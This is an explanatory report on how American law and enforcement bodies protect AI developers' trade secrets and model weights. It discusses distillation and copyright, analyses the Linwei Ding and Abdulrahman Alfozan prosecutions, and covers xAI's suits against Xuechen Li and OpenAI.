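# Will the State Enforce Trade-Secret and Model-Weight Protections at AI Developers?

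## What is protected, and who can enforce it

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend large sums on training models and then try to stop others from copying them. They rely on trade-secret law, contracts, licences and their own security measures. The legal protections work only if a public authority enforces them, since a company cannot search a rival's servers or jail a thief. Governments also have a reason to act against the developers themselves, because a firm that guards a powerful model poorly may harm others as well as itself. It is hard to predict how far governments will do either, because the law was written before these models existed and courts have decided few cases. Most of those cases, and therefore most of the rules, are American.

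### Four assets and how a developer loses them

An AI developer's most valuable single object is usually the file that holds a trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a trained model as this file plus a much smaller one that sets out the model's structure. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief could run a stolen one without the developer's safeguards. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

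Algorithmic secrets are the undisclosed methods, code, data recipes and infrastructure designs behind a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside inspection of the leading AI developers, reports that at least two of them have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and suggests that many more cases have stayed hidden.

Model outputs, the text and code that a model returns to customers, are a more unusual asset because the developer sells them to anyone who pays. A single answer is worth little to a competitor, but millions can be used to train a competing model, a technique known as distillation.

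The last asset is a laboratory's unreleased plans: what it intends to build, when it will release it and whom it is negotiating with. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, who was accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. If the accusation is right, he was trying to record conversations there. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*.

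Weights and code leave a company mainly through insiders and intruders. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) stresses that an outside attacker must first break through the company's defences, whereas an employee starts with a valid login and knows where things are. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. It cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND that recommends cutting the number of people with access. The auditing paper describes companies that engineer their public service well but leave weight storage or internal code repositories comparatively exposed to intruders.

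A rival can also learn a developer's secrets by hiring a senior engineer who knows which approaches the developer tried and abandoned, and why, even if no files change hands. Mondaq's *AI And Trade Secret Protection* argues that such knowledge can be worth more than anything in the repository and that forensic tools cannot find it because nobody wrote it down. Distillation requires neither an insider nor a break-in. A competitor opens accounts, asks the model questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, but the competitor never obtains the original weights.

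### The trade-secret test, applied to a weight file

American federal law has one definition of a trade secret for criminal cases and private suits alike. It stands in section 1839 of title 18, the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), and takes in nearly every kind of business, scientific or technical information, however someone stores it. What narrows it are the conditions attached. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, sets them out as three elements:

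1. The information is actually secret: others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The information has actual or potential economic value of its own because it is secret.

A closed weight file easily meets the first element, because the developer has not published its billions of numbers and no one could work them out from general knowledge. It should also meet the third, since a competitor with the file would save most of the cost of training. An open-weight model fails the first element, whatever its licence terms, because its developer has put the file on the internet for anyone to download.

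A developer could lose on the second element, reasonable measures, which courts judge by the circumstances. According to the law firm Sidley Austin's chapter in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), owners typically combine tiered access, encryption, monitoring for unauthorised extraction, restricted repositories, staff training and confidentiality contracts. The chapter adds that reasonable measures must also include controls made for AI, because AI assets can leak in distinctive ways, for instance when an employee pastes confidential material into an outside chatbot. The statute does not require perfect security, and a theft does not by itself prove that the measures were unreasonable. But if a laboratory let hundreds of employees copy its weights without a log, that would be a defendant's best argument that its measures were unreasonable.

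To win a claim, the owner must show both that it had a trade secret and that someone misappropriated it. Misappropriation means acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, or disclosing or using it in breach of a duty. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation. A rival that reaches the same training method through its own experiments is therefore not liable to the first inventor.

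That exception also makes distillation hard to classify. A competitor who pays for access and studies how a model behaves looks much like an engineer who buys a machine and takes it apart. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out this analogy and the reply that distillation targets the learned reasoning inside the product, which the seller never offered for sale. The analogy is weaker still if the competitor used false identities to get access, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

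### Why copyright adds little

Copyright probably does not protect model weights. It would suit AI developers, as it has long suited software companies, because it binds people who have signed no contract and still applies after publication. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the fullest argument that weights do not qualify. American copyright requires a human author who exercised creative control over the work. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. Henderson and Lemley compare the developer to a person who instructs a commissioned artist, the same comparison the US Copyright Office uses for people who write prompts. They also argue that the Copyright Act excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and that weights are in effect the procedure by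 which a model turns an input into an output.

One objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though hardly anyone can read it, and that a person who downloads weights copies them just as literally. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, while weights are not a translation of anything a human wrote. They also reject the idea that weights are a protected compilation of the training data, because the United States has no separate database right, developers seldom own the data, and gathering whatever is on the internet is not a creative selection. A developer could try to claim that its model stores works that it does own, but it would then be making the same argument that authors and publishers are making against AI companies in court.

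Copyright may still protect model weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters amounts to authorship of the weights. It also considers whether weights are a compressed copy of the training set or a derivative of it, which would help whoever holds rights in that data, often someone other than the developer. According to Sidley Austin's chapter in Chambers, no American decision had squarely established copyright in weights by mid-2026. The chapter also describes patent protection as unlikely, because bare numerical values fall outside the categories that patent law covers. The position in Europe seems similar. The European Union has a database right, but Dreyfus' *How to Protect an AI Trained Model* (2026) concludes that a trained model does not qualify for it and that trade secrecy is the main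 protection for weights.

The owner can rely on contract and trade-secret law, which have different limits. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that some open-weight licences forbid using a model or its outputs to train a competing one, but a third party who finds those outputs posted online never accepted that term. Trade-secret law also applies to a rival who receives a stolen file from someone else and has reason to know where it came from, but it depends on the secret staying secret. Once a thief has posted the weights publicly and thousands of people have copied them, the owner still has a claim against the thief but little hope of getting the secret back.

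### Acting for a developer, and acting against one

Talk of "enforcing" the protection of AI models mixes up two activities. The state can act on a developer's behalf against a person or company that took something from it, or it can act against the developer for guarding its assets badly or making false claims about how it guards them. Washington had proposals of both kinds before it in July 2026. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* reported that the Trump administration was reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models, and that two members of Congress had introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill concerns danger in general rather than weight security, but its target is plainly the developer.

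Prosecutors can bring charges for trade-secret theft under the Economic Espionage Act or a related law. The owner can also sue, in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or under the similar statutes of most states. The court can order the defendant to stop and award damages, which it can increase for wilful and malicious conduct. The National Law Review's *AI May Be the Missing Link to Your Company's Trade Secret Theft* explains that a federal suit must be filed within three years of when the owner discovered the misappropriation or should have. The state provides the judge and the power to compel, but the owner has to start the case and pay for it. Export-control and sanctions officials can act without a lawsuit or a conviction. They can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which cuts it off from controlled American goods unless the supplier has a licence.

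Other authorities can act against the developer itself. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, polices deceptive business practices and has signalled an interest in those that involve AI. A false statement about security could count as deceptive, but this route depends on the developer having made a statement. Some developers have publicly committed to securing their weights against criminal groups and insiders, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records, and others have promised nothing. Regulators with AI statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, can impose duties that do not depend on a promise. Government buyers can simply refuse to contract with a developer. *AI Security Priorities* points out that companies without proper vetting of their staff cannot bid for classified work. Export-control officials can also have a role, because a licensing rule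 for weights would bind a developer that wants to send them abroad.

Trade-secret enforcement and security regulation can interfere with each other. A developer that reports a theft has to show that its security was reasonable, and a regulator may conclude from the same evidence that it was not. A company with weak security therefore has a reason not to report a theft.

### Five conditions for enforcement

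The state can act successfully against whoever takes trade secrets or model weights only if somebody detects the breach, investigators attribute it to a particular person or company, a law covers the conduct, an authority is willing to act, and that authority can reach the defendant.

How easily a leak can be detected depends on how the information gets out. Staff at OpenAI found a recorder behind a television. An engineer who simply remembers the information leaves no trace, and a patient intruder may leave very little.

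Attribution means showing who took a secret and, separately, that a rival used it. In ordinary software cases, the product itself may contain evidence of copying. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a suit in which the software company Autodesk alleged that a competitor's program had the same odd bugs as its own. A stolen training method leaves no such evidence that an outsider can see, and even the people who build large models cannot fully explain what happens inside them.

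It is easiest to tell whether a law applies when someone copies a weight file. The law on distillation is unsettled. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* quotes a trade-secret litigator who said in June 2026 that it was not clear that distillation was illegal. Prosecutors can sometimes avoid this kind of gap by charging a different offence. They charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. That offence does not require proof that the conversations contained a trade secret.

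Enforcement depends partly on what the government and owners choose to prioritize. The director of the FBI called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities when he announced that arrest. Owners have been less willing to enforce their terms of use. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or an injunction for a breach of those terms. The government's reach depends mostly on geography. Agents can arrest an engineer in San Francisco but not a company in Beijing, so officials turn to the Entity List, which works through the American firms that might trade with that company.

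An invented example shows how quickly these conditions add up. Suppose that each one holds with probability 0.7, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that a breach ends in enforcement is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. Out of 1,000 breaches, somebody detects 700. Investigators attribute 490 of those, a law covers 343, an authority is willing to act on 240, and in 168 the defendant is within reach. Every single step was more likely than not to succeed, and five breaches in six still went unpunished.

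If one condition falls to 0.1, for example because most of the takers are abroad, the product becomes 0.7⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.024, and only 24 of the 1,000 breaches lead to enforcement. The total is the same whichever of the five conditions is weak, but the best remedy depends on which one it is. Better monitoring that raises detection from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the total to 31, while the same 0.2 improvement in the weak condition, from 0.1 to 0.3, would increase it to 72. Even if the other four conditions were certain to be met, the total could not exceed 100 while the weak one stayed at 0.1.

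The figures are made up, and real values surely differ from one route to another. The pattern is entirely different when the state acts against a domestic developer, because the company has a known address and identifying and reaching it is rarely difficult. The uncertainties are whether anyone outside the company learns how weak its security is, whether a law requires it to do better, and whether an authority wants to act.

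## Prosecuting employees: the Google and OpenAI cases

Employees are usually the easiest people to prosecute for stealing an AI developer's secrets. The company knows who they are, its logs record much of what they do, and they live where the police can arrest them. Prosecutors had all of these advantages in the case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury convicted him on every count in January 2026, but the judge later threw out half of the convictions and sentenced him to just under a year in prison. Prosecutors have since charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. His case is at a much earlier stage, and they have not yet proved anything against him.

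### What Ding took and how Google found out

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where it trains AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines and the programs that coordinate them. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged that he began uploading such documents to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. He copied the contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Google had a system that logged certain transfers out of its network, but using Notes in this way helped him avoid immediate detection.

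Prosecutors sorted the alleged secrets into seven categories, none of which was model weights. Three covered the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip Google designs, and included the specifications of its components, the design of the chips and the machines that hold them, and the software that manages them. Two covered Google's machines and software for graphics processing units (GPUs), the AI chips it buys from another company. The other two covered the SmartNIC, a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together, the documents described how to make thousands of chips work as one computer. These secrets were algorithmic, and a rival who had them would still have needed to obtain the chips and train a model.

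Published figures for the size of the theft vary because they count different things. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages. Prosecutors presented only 105 of those documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). After the verdict, the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* put the confidential material containing those secrets at more than 2,000 pages.

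Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a young Beijing company called Rongshu emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, paying about $14,800 a month. Ding spent that winter in China and met investors for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. That month he also sent Zhisuan's members a document containing a proposal to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

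Google first caught Ding over a later, smaller upload. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he sent more files to a second personal account. When a Google investigator asked about them, he said he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the thousand or more files in the first account. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

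On 29 December Google learned of the conference pitch, locked Ding's laptop and searched his network history, where it found the earlier uploads. Google's camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

Google's own records were therefore enough to identify the culprit, but nobody looked at them for nineteen months. A second round of copying and a public sales pitch prompted the search. A quieter employee who had stopped copying in May 2023 might well have left with everything.

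### Theft and economic espionage

Federal agents arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). In February 2025, a grand jury replaced the original indictment with one containing seven counts of theft, one for each category of secrets, and seven counts of economic espionage over the same material.

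Both offences are in the Economic Espionage Act, and both require prosecutors to show that the information met the statutory definition of a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without permission. They differ mainly in what the defendant must have intended or known.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
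| Who benefits | The defendant intends an economic benefit for anyone other than the owner | The defendant intends or knows that a foreign government, instrumentality or agent will benefit |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant intends or knows that the theft will injure the owner | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
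| Maximum for an individual, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

A foreign instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or manages, so the term can include a state university or a state-owned company. Ding argued before trial that "espionage" must mean more than this, and that no government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Courthouse News reported that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, held that the text of section 1831 requires no such contact with a government. He also rejected the argument that a defendant must have disclosed the secrets. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that he found an "adequate showing" of intent to benefit foreign government entities, which was enough to let the charge go to a jury. The evidence included a company memo about partnerships with Chinese public universities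 and local governments.

On that reading, an engineer who steals a design to sell a product to a state university can be guilty of economic espionage, even if he never meets an official. Prosecutors still have to prove what he intended when he took it, which was the hardest thing to prove in Ding's case.

### Were the documents really secret?

The trial opened on 12 January 2026, and the defence began by denying that Google's documents were trade secrets. Prosecutors could point to the safeguards alleged in the indictment to show that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect them. The company guarded its buildings, required two-factor logins, logged file transfers and compared badge records with network addresses to detect employees who appeared to be in two places at once. Every employee signed a confidentiality agreement and took security training. Prosecutors also alleged that Google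 gave access to the seven categories of secrets only to employees whose jobs related to them.

Ding's lawyers answered that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google labelled its files incoherently. They told the jury that one item marked "Confidential" was an image of a cartoon. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that they also argued that much of the technology already appeared in Google's published patents.

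The defence claimed that 160,000 employees had access to many of the 105 documents, though not all of them. Such access does not necessarily destroy secrecy, because the test concerns what outsiders know, and employees who have promised to keep the information confidential are not outsiders. The number is still awkward for Google, because a company that opens its designs to so many employees cannot easily say that it restricts access by job. The jury nevertheless convicted on all seven theft counts after three hours, and Chhabria upheld those convictions in June. Another jury might decide differently if the developer had fewer contracts, weaker logs or no restrictions by role.

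On economic value, the defence compared each document to one piece of a large puzzle. It argued that the real value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on data centres, and that knowing what Google does was worth little by itself. Prosecutors replied that the documents let Ding skip large parts of the design process for an AI supercomputer, on which Google had spent a decade. They also cited his claim to investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's system. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that, in closing, they compared the timing of his uploads with his investor meetings and argued that he copied more documents whenever investors asked for more technical detail. That timeline was probably their best evidence of value, since it suggested that investors wanted this information.

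The patent and puzzle arguments would be much harder to make about a stolen weight file, because no patent discloses it and it is close to a finished product.

### Did prosecutors turn company rules into crimes?

Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told the jurors that being a bad employee is not a crime. She argued that Google and the prosecutors had turned the company's rules for staff into criminal law. Her argument has some merit, because much of what the jury heard about was misconduct that an employer would normally punish by dismissal: a secret second job, a borrowed badge, and work files in a personal account.

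Section 1832 also requires intent to turn the secrets to someone's economic benefit at the owner's expense. An engineer who keeps old design notes out of vanity, or as a record of his achievements, has breached his contract but lacks that intent. Ding gave Google this kind of explanation in December 2023. It was implausible because he had founded a company to sell a competing system and had promised, in documents and pitches, to copy Google's. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that when Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on 29 June, he wrote that the government had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors would have had a far weaker case against someone who had copied the same files but had not started a company.

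The defence also stressed that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. This could affect his sentence, but it is not a defence to the charge, because the offence is complete when a person copies a trade secret with the required intent. The owner and the police can therefore act before a competitor builds something with it. This is especially helpful when training methods are stolen, because their use is hard to prove.

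### Why the espionage convictions fell

The jury also convicted Ding on all seven espionage counts on 29 January 2026, and the FBI called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Prosecutors relied on three documents from late 2023. In November, Ding circulated slides to Zhisuan's staff that cited Chinese government policies on AI. In December, he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, which pays researchers abroad to bring their knowledge to China, and wrote that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. An internal memo of 14 December proposed selling services to state-controlled bodies. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two Chinese government-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

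The indictment charged Ding over copying between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, but the evidence about government customers began in September 2023. Chhabria raised the gap at hearings in May and June, and said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

The prosecutor Casey Boome replied that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with Chinese state bodies. The government also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer. By then he had written or was writing the documents about government business, so counting the download as a theft would have removed the time gap between the theft and the documents. Chhabria objected that the theft was already complete in April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury to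 treat the download as a separate theft. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said a few sentences at trial could have fixed the problem.

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the government. He wrote that, at most, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

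The ruling leaves the broad reading of section 1831 in place. Prosecutors must allege in the charges that the defendant had the required intent at the moment of the theft, and they must argue this to the jury. That will often be difficult with a start-up founder, who may copy the technology first and look for customers afterwards. If his customers are private companies, the charge fails even if their country's government is pleased.

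### A short sentence, then sanctions

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He called the conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Twelve days earlier, he had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Atkins (2026) in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports it as $25,000.

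The sentence was well below the ten-year maximum on each count but above the standard range. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that this range was zero to six months and that Chhabria thought it did not fully reflect how serious the conduct was. Federal sentencing guidelines tie the recommended term for theft largely to financial loss. A range starting at zero suggests the court could attribute little or no loss to documents Ding had not used. The guidelines could produce a longer term for stolen weights, because the developer could cite its spending on training, but Google had also spent heavily on the technology Ding took.

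Courts sometimes impose longer terms for trade-secret theft. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole American missile-detection technology, received 46 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. The technology was developed for the government, which may explain much of the difference.

Ding is appealing his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October. Prosecutors could in principle also appeal the acquittal on the espionage counts. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard demanding because the question is whether any reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence.

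In October, without waiting for the appeal, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). It may have used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which allows sanctions over trade-secret theft. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the first action under that statute, in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies. Sanctions need no conviction, so the government could penalise the Chinese entities even though a judge had found no proof of intent to benefit the Chinese state two months earlier.

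### The recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder in the executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of the television. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one, which the FBI says filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on 9 October. These are allegations from a criminal complaint, and no court has yet tested them.

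The first charge against Alfozan was interception, which also covers attempts. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) names no trade-secret offence, although the local prosecutor spoke of people who seek to steal American technology. Prosecutors probably chose interception because of the difference in what they must prove. For interception, they need evidence that he planted the device to capture private conversations, but they don't need to show that it worked.

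To charge trade-secret theft, prosecutors would have to identify specific information he had obtained, show that it was secret and valuable, and prove that he meant to use it for someone else's economic benefit. They could hardly have done that in early October. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and the complaint did not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings, as ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) notes. Prosecutors also had little time. They later disclosed that he had been due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh three days after the arrest.

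OpenAI said in mid-October that it had no indication "at this time" that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. The statement was reassuring, but it was limited to what the company knew then and did not cover what executives discuss in meetings. According to the complaint, conversations in that room often concerned unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and a recorder could capture all of these without access to a server.

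Prosecutors made further allegations when they argued in an October memorandum that Alfozan should stay in custody. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they alleged that he had used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build and encrypt a continuous recorder. OpenAI executives had met government officials in the same room around the days the device was there. Prosecutors also alleged that throughout 2025 and 2026 he had exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative. By their account, he agreed but said he would not leave until his OpenAI stock vested.

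A November filing contained the first claims that Alfozan had obtained something of value. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI in September. Prosecutors said that he had made transcripts with AI tools, sorted them by date and uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox. They said many of the recordings involved "what may be trade secrets", and alleged that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Alfozan denies that he was stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia and has asked for release on a $1 million bond.

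Chhabria is again the judge. According to Engadget, he had already expressed doubt about holding Alfozan without evidence for a more serious charge, and he was due to hear the bond request on 24 November. By then prosecutors had spent six weeks on the case, and their wording was still tentative ("may be").

If prosecutors do bring an espionage charge, their allegations fit section 1831 better than the evidence against Ding did. Ding's contacts were businessmen, whereas Alfozan's allegedly included a royal and people linked to the government. The alleged messages also began before the recordings, so prosecutors would not have to infer an earlier intent from later conduct. But a recruiting message does not ask for secrets, and an engineer can accept a job in his home country without planning to bring any. Prosecutors would need evidence that Alfozan made the recordings for the benefit of someone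 there. Uploading a file to Dropbox does not show that anyone else received it, although section 1831 would not require them to prove that.

### Cases against foreign companies take much longer

Ding's case took 22 months from arrest to verdict, but prosecuting the foreign company that stands to gain from a theft can take several times as long. On 24 November 2026, after a three-month trial, a jury in New York convicted the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and three of its subsidiaries. The Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) lists sanctions violations, lies to banks, money laundering and the theft of trade secrets from American companies. Prosecutors announced their first charges in January 2019 and added the trade-secret conspiracy in February 2020, so that part of the case took almost seven years. Two of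 the subsidiaries in the scheme were American companies, which gave the government far more leverage than it would have over an AI laboratory that operates only in China.

Other cases of this kind have produced no conviction. Prosecutors charged the Pangang Group over DuPont's method of making a white pigment, the first time they had used the Economic Espionage Act against a company owned by the Chinese government. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that they dropped the charges mid-trial with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. The chipmaker Fujian Jinhua won an acquittal on charges over technology from the American memory manufacturer Micron, according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*. The US government had put the company on the Entity List before the verdict.

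A seven-year prosecution may still deter companies that want to do business in America for decades, but it does little to help an AI developer whose stolen model will be obsolete within a year or two. A criminal case can protect current secrets only if agents find the employee in time to seize the files before they leave the country, as agents tried to do in Ding's case.

### Suspicion of foreign-born researchers

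Critics object that prosecutions like these cast suspicion on engineers and scientists because of where they were born. The objection developed during the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Many of its cases involved no theft. Prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese affiliations from the agencies that funded them. The American Institute of Physics reported criticism that prosecutors were pursuing people who had at worst committed minor administrative infractions.

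The best-known failure was the case of Anming Hu, whom prosecutors accused of deceiving NASA about his ties to China. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge then acquitted him. His lawyer says in Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* that the FBI had been told to find Chinese espionage and made up a crime.

The department replied at the time that concealment mattered even without theft, because it reflected a systematic effort by the Chinese government to exploit American research. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 but said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, describes Ding's case as the kind of brazen theft of critical technology that the department then wanted to prosecute. The theft convictions support that description. Ding took real secrets,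 lied about them and advertised what he could build.

The espionage counts are harder to defend. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to trial, but later found too little evidence for them. Ding also argued that prosecutors had removed potential jurors of Chinese descent because of their race. Chhabria rejected that claim in June 2026, finding the prosecutors' reasons credible and race-neutral, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026).

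Both sides can therefore find support in the Ding case. The government had good reason to prosecute him as a thief, but it overreached when it also called him a spy. Prosecutors risk similar overreach in the Alfozan case. Messages from home about a job, family abroad and a ticket to Riyadh are relevant if he recorded his employers' meetings, but many innocent foreign engineers could have similar messages, family ties and travel plans. The recorder and the audio files are much better evidence, because they would incriminate an engineer of any nationality.

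## Suing a rival: xAI against OpenAI

A developer that believes a competitor has profited from its secrets can sue without waiting for prosecutors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and maker of the Grok chatbot, tried this in 2025. It first sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and obtained a court order against him within five days. It then sued OpenAI, which had offered Li a job. Judge Rita Lin, who handled both cases in San Francisco, dismissed the suit against OpenAI twice.

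### The order against Xuechen Li

Li was one of xAI's earliest engineers. xAI alleged that he copied its entire source code to a personal cloud account while OpenAI was recruiting him. It also said he confessed in August 2025, at two meetings and in a handwritten note, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li then let the company search his devices, but xAI said he had already changed the password to an important account and had not disclosed others.

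Lin signed a temporary restraining order on 2 September, five days after xAI filed suit. *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his personal devices, online accounts and passwords. Examiners then had up to 14 days to find and delete xAI's material, and Li could not delete anything himself. He also had to list every place where he had stored the material, answer written questions within seven days and give sworn testimony within ten.

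The order also barred Li from any role involving generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information was gone. The order covered whatever his employment contract defined as confidential, so the parties did not first have to settle which files met the legal test for a trade secret.

Li's lawyer accepted that Lin would issue some order but objected that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Lin let Li raise that objection to the requirements that he surrender devices and answer questions, and asked both sides for written arguments. She saw no self-incrimination problem with the bans on using the files, destroying evidence or working for a competitor.

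Li risked prosecution because the FBI was investigating xAI's allegations. In *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026), the litigator Sarah Tishler says that if Li refuses to answer in the civil case, xAI can ask the court to hold his silence against him, but if he answers, prosecutors may use what he says.

The order led OpenAI to withdraw its job offer. xAI's suit against Li was still pending in June 2026, and he denied wrongdoing, according to Konduparty (2026).

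### When a hiring company is liable

In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of hiring eight of its engineers and executives to get at its secrets. An employee's theft does not automatically make the next employer liable under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The owner must first show that the information was a trade secret, and then connect the company to it in at least one of these ways:

1. The company itself acquired the secret, knowing or having reason to know that someone had obtained it by improper means, or it disclosed or used the secret without permission.
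2. The company directed or encouraged the employee to take or reveal it.
3. The employee used the secret in the new job, within the scope of that job and at least partly for the new employer's benefit. The company can then be liable even if it had forbidden the conduct.

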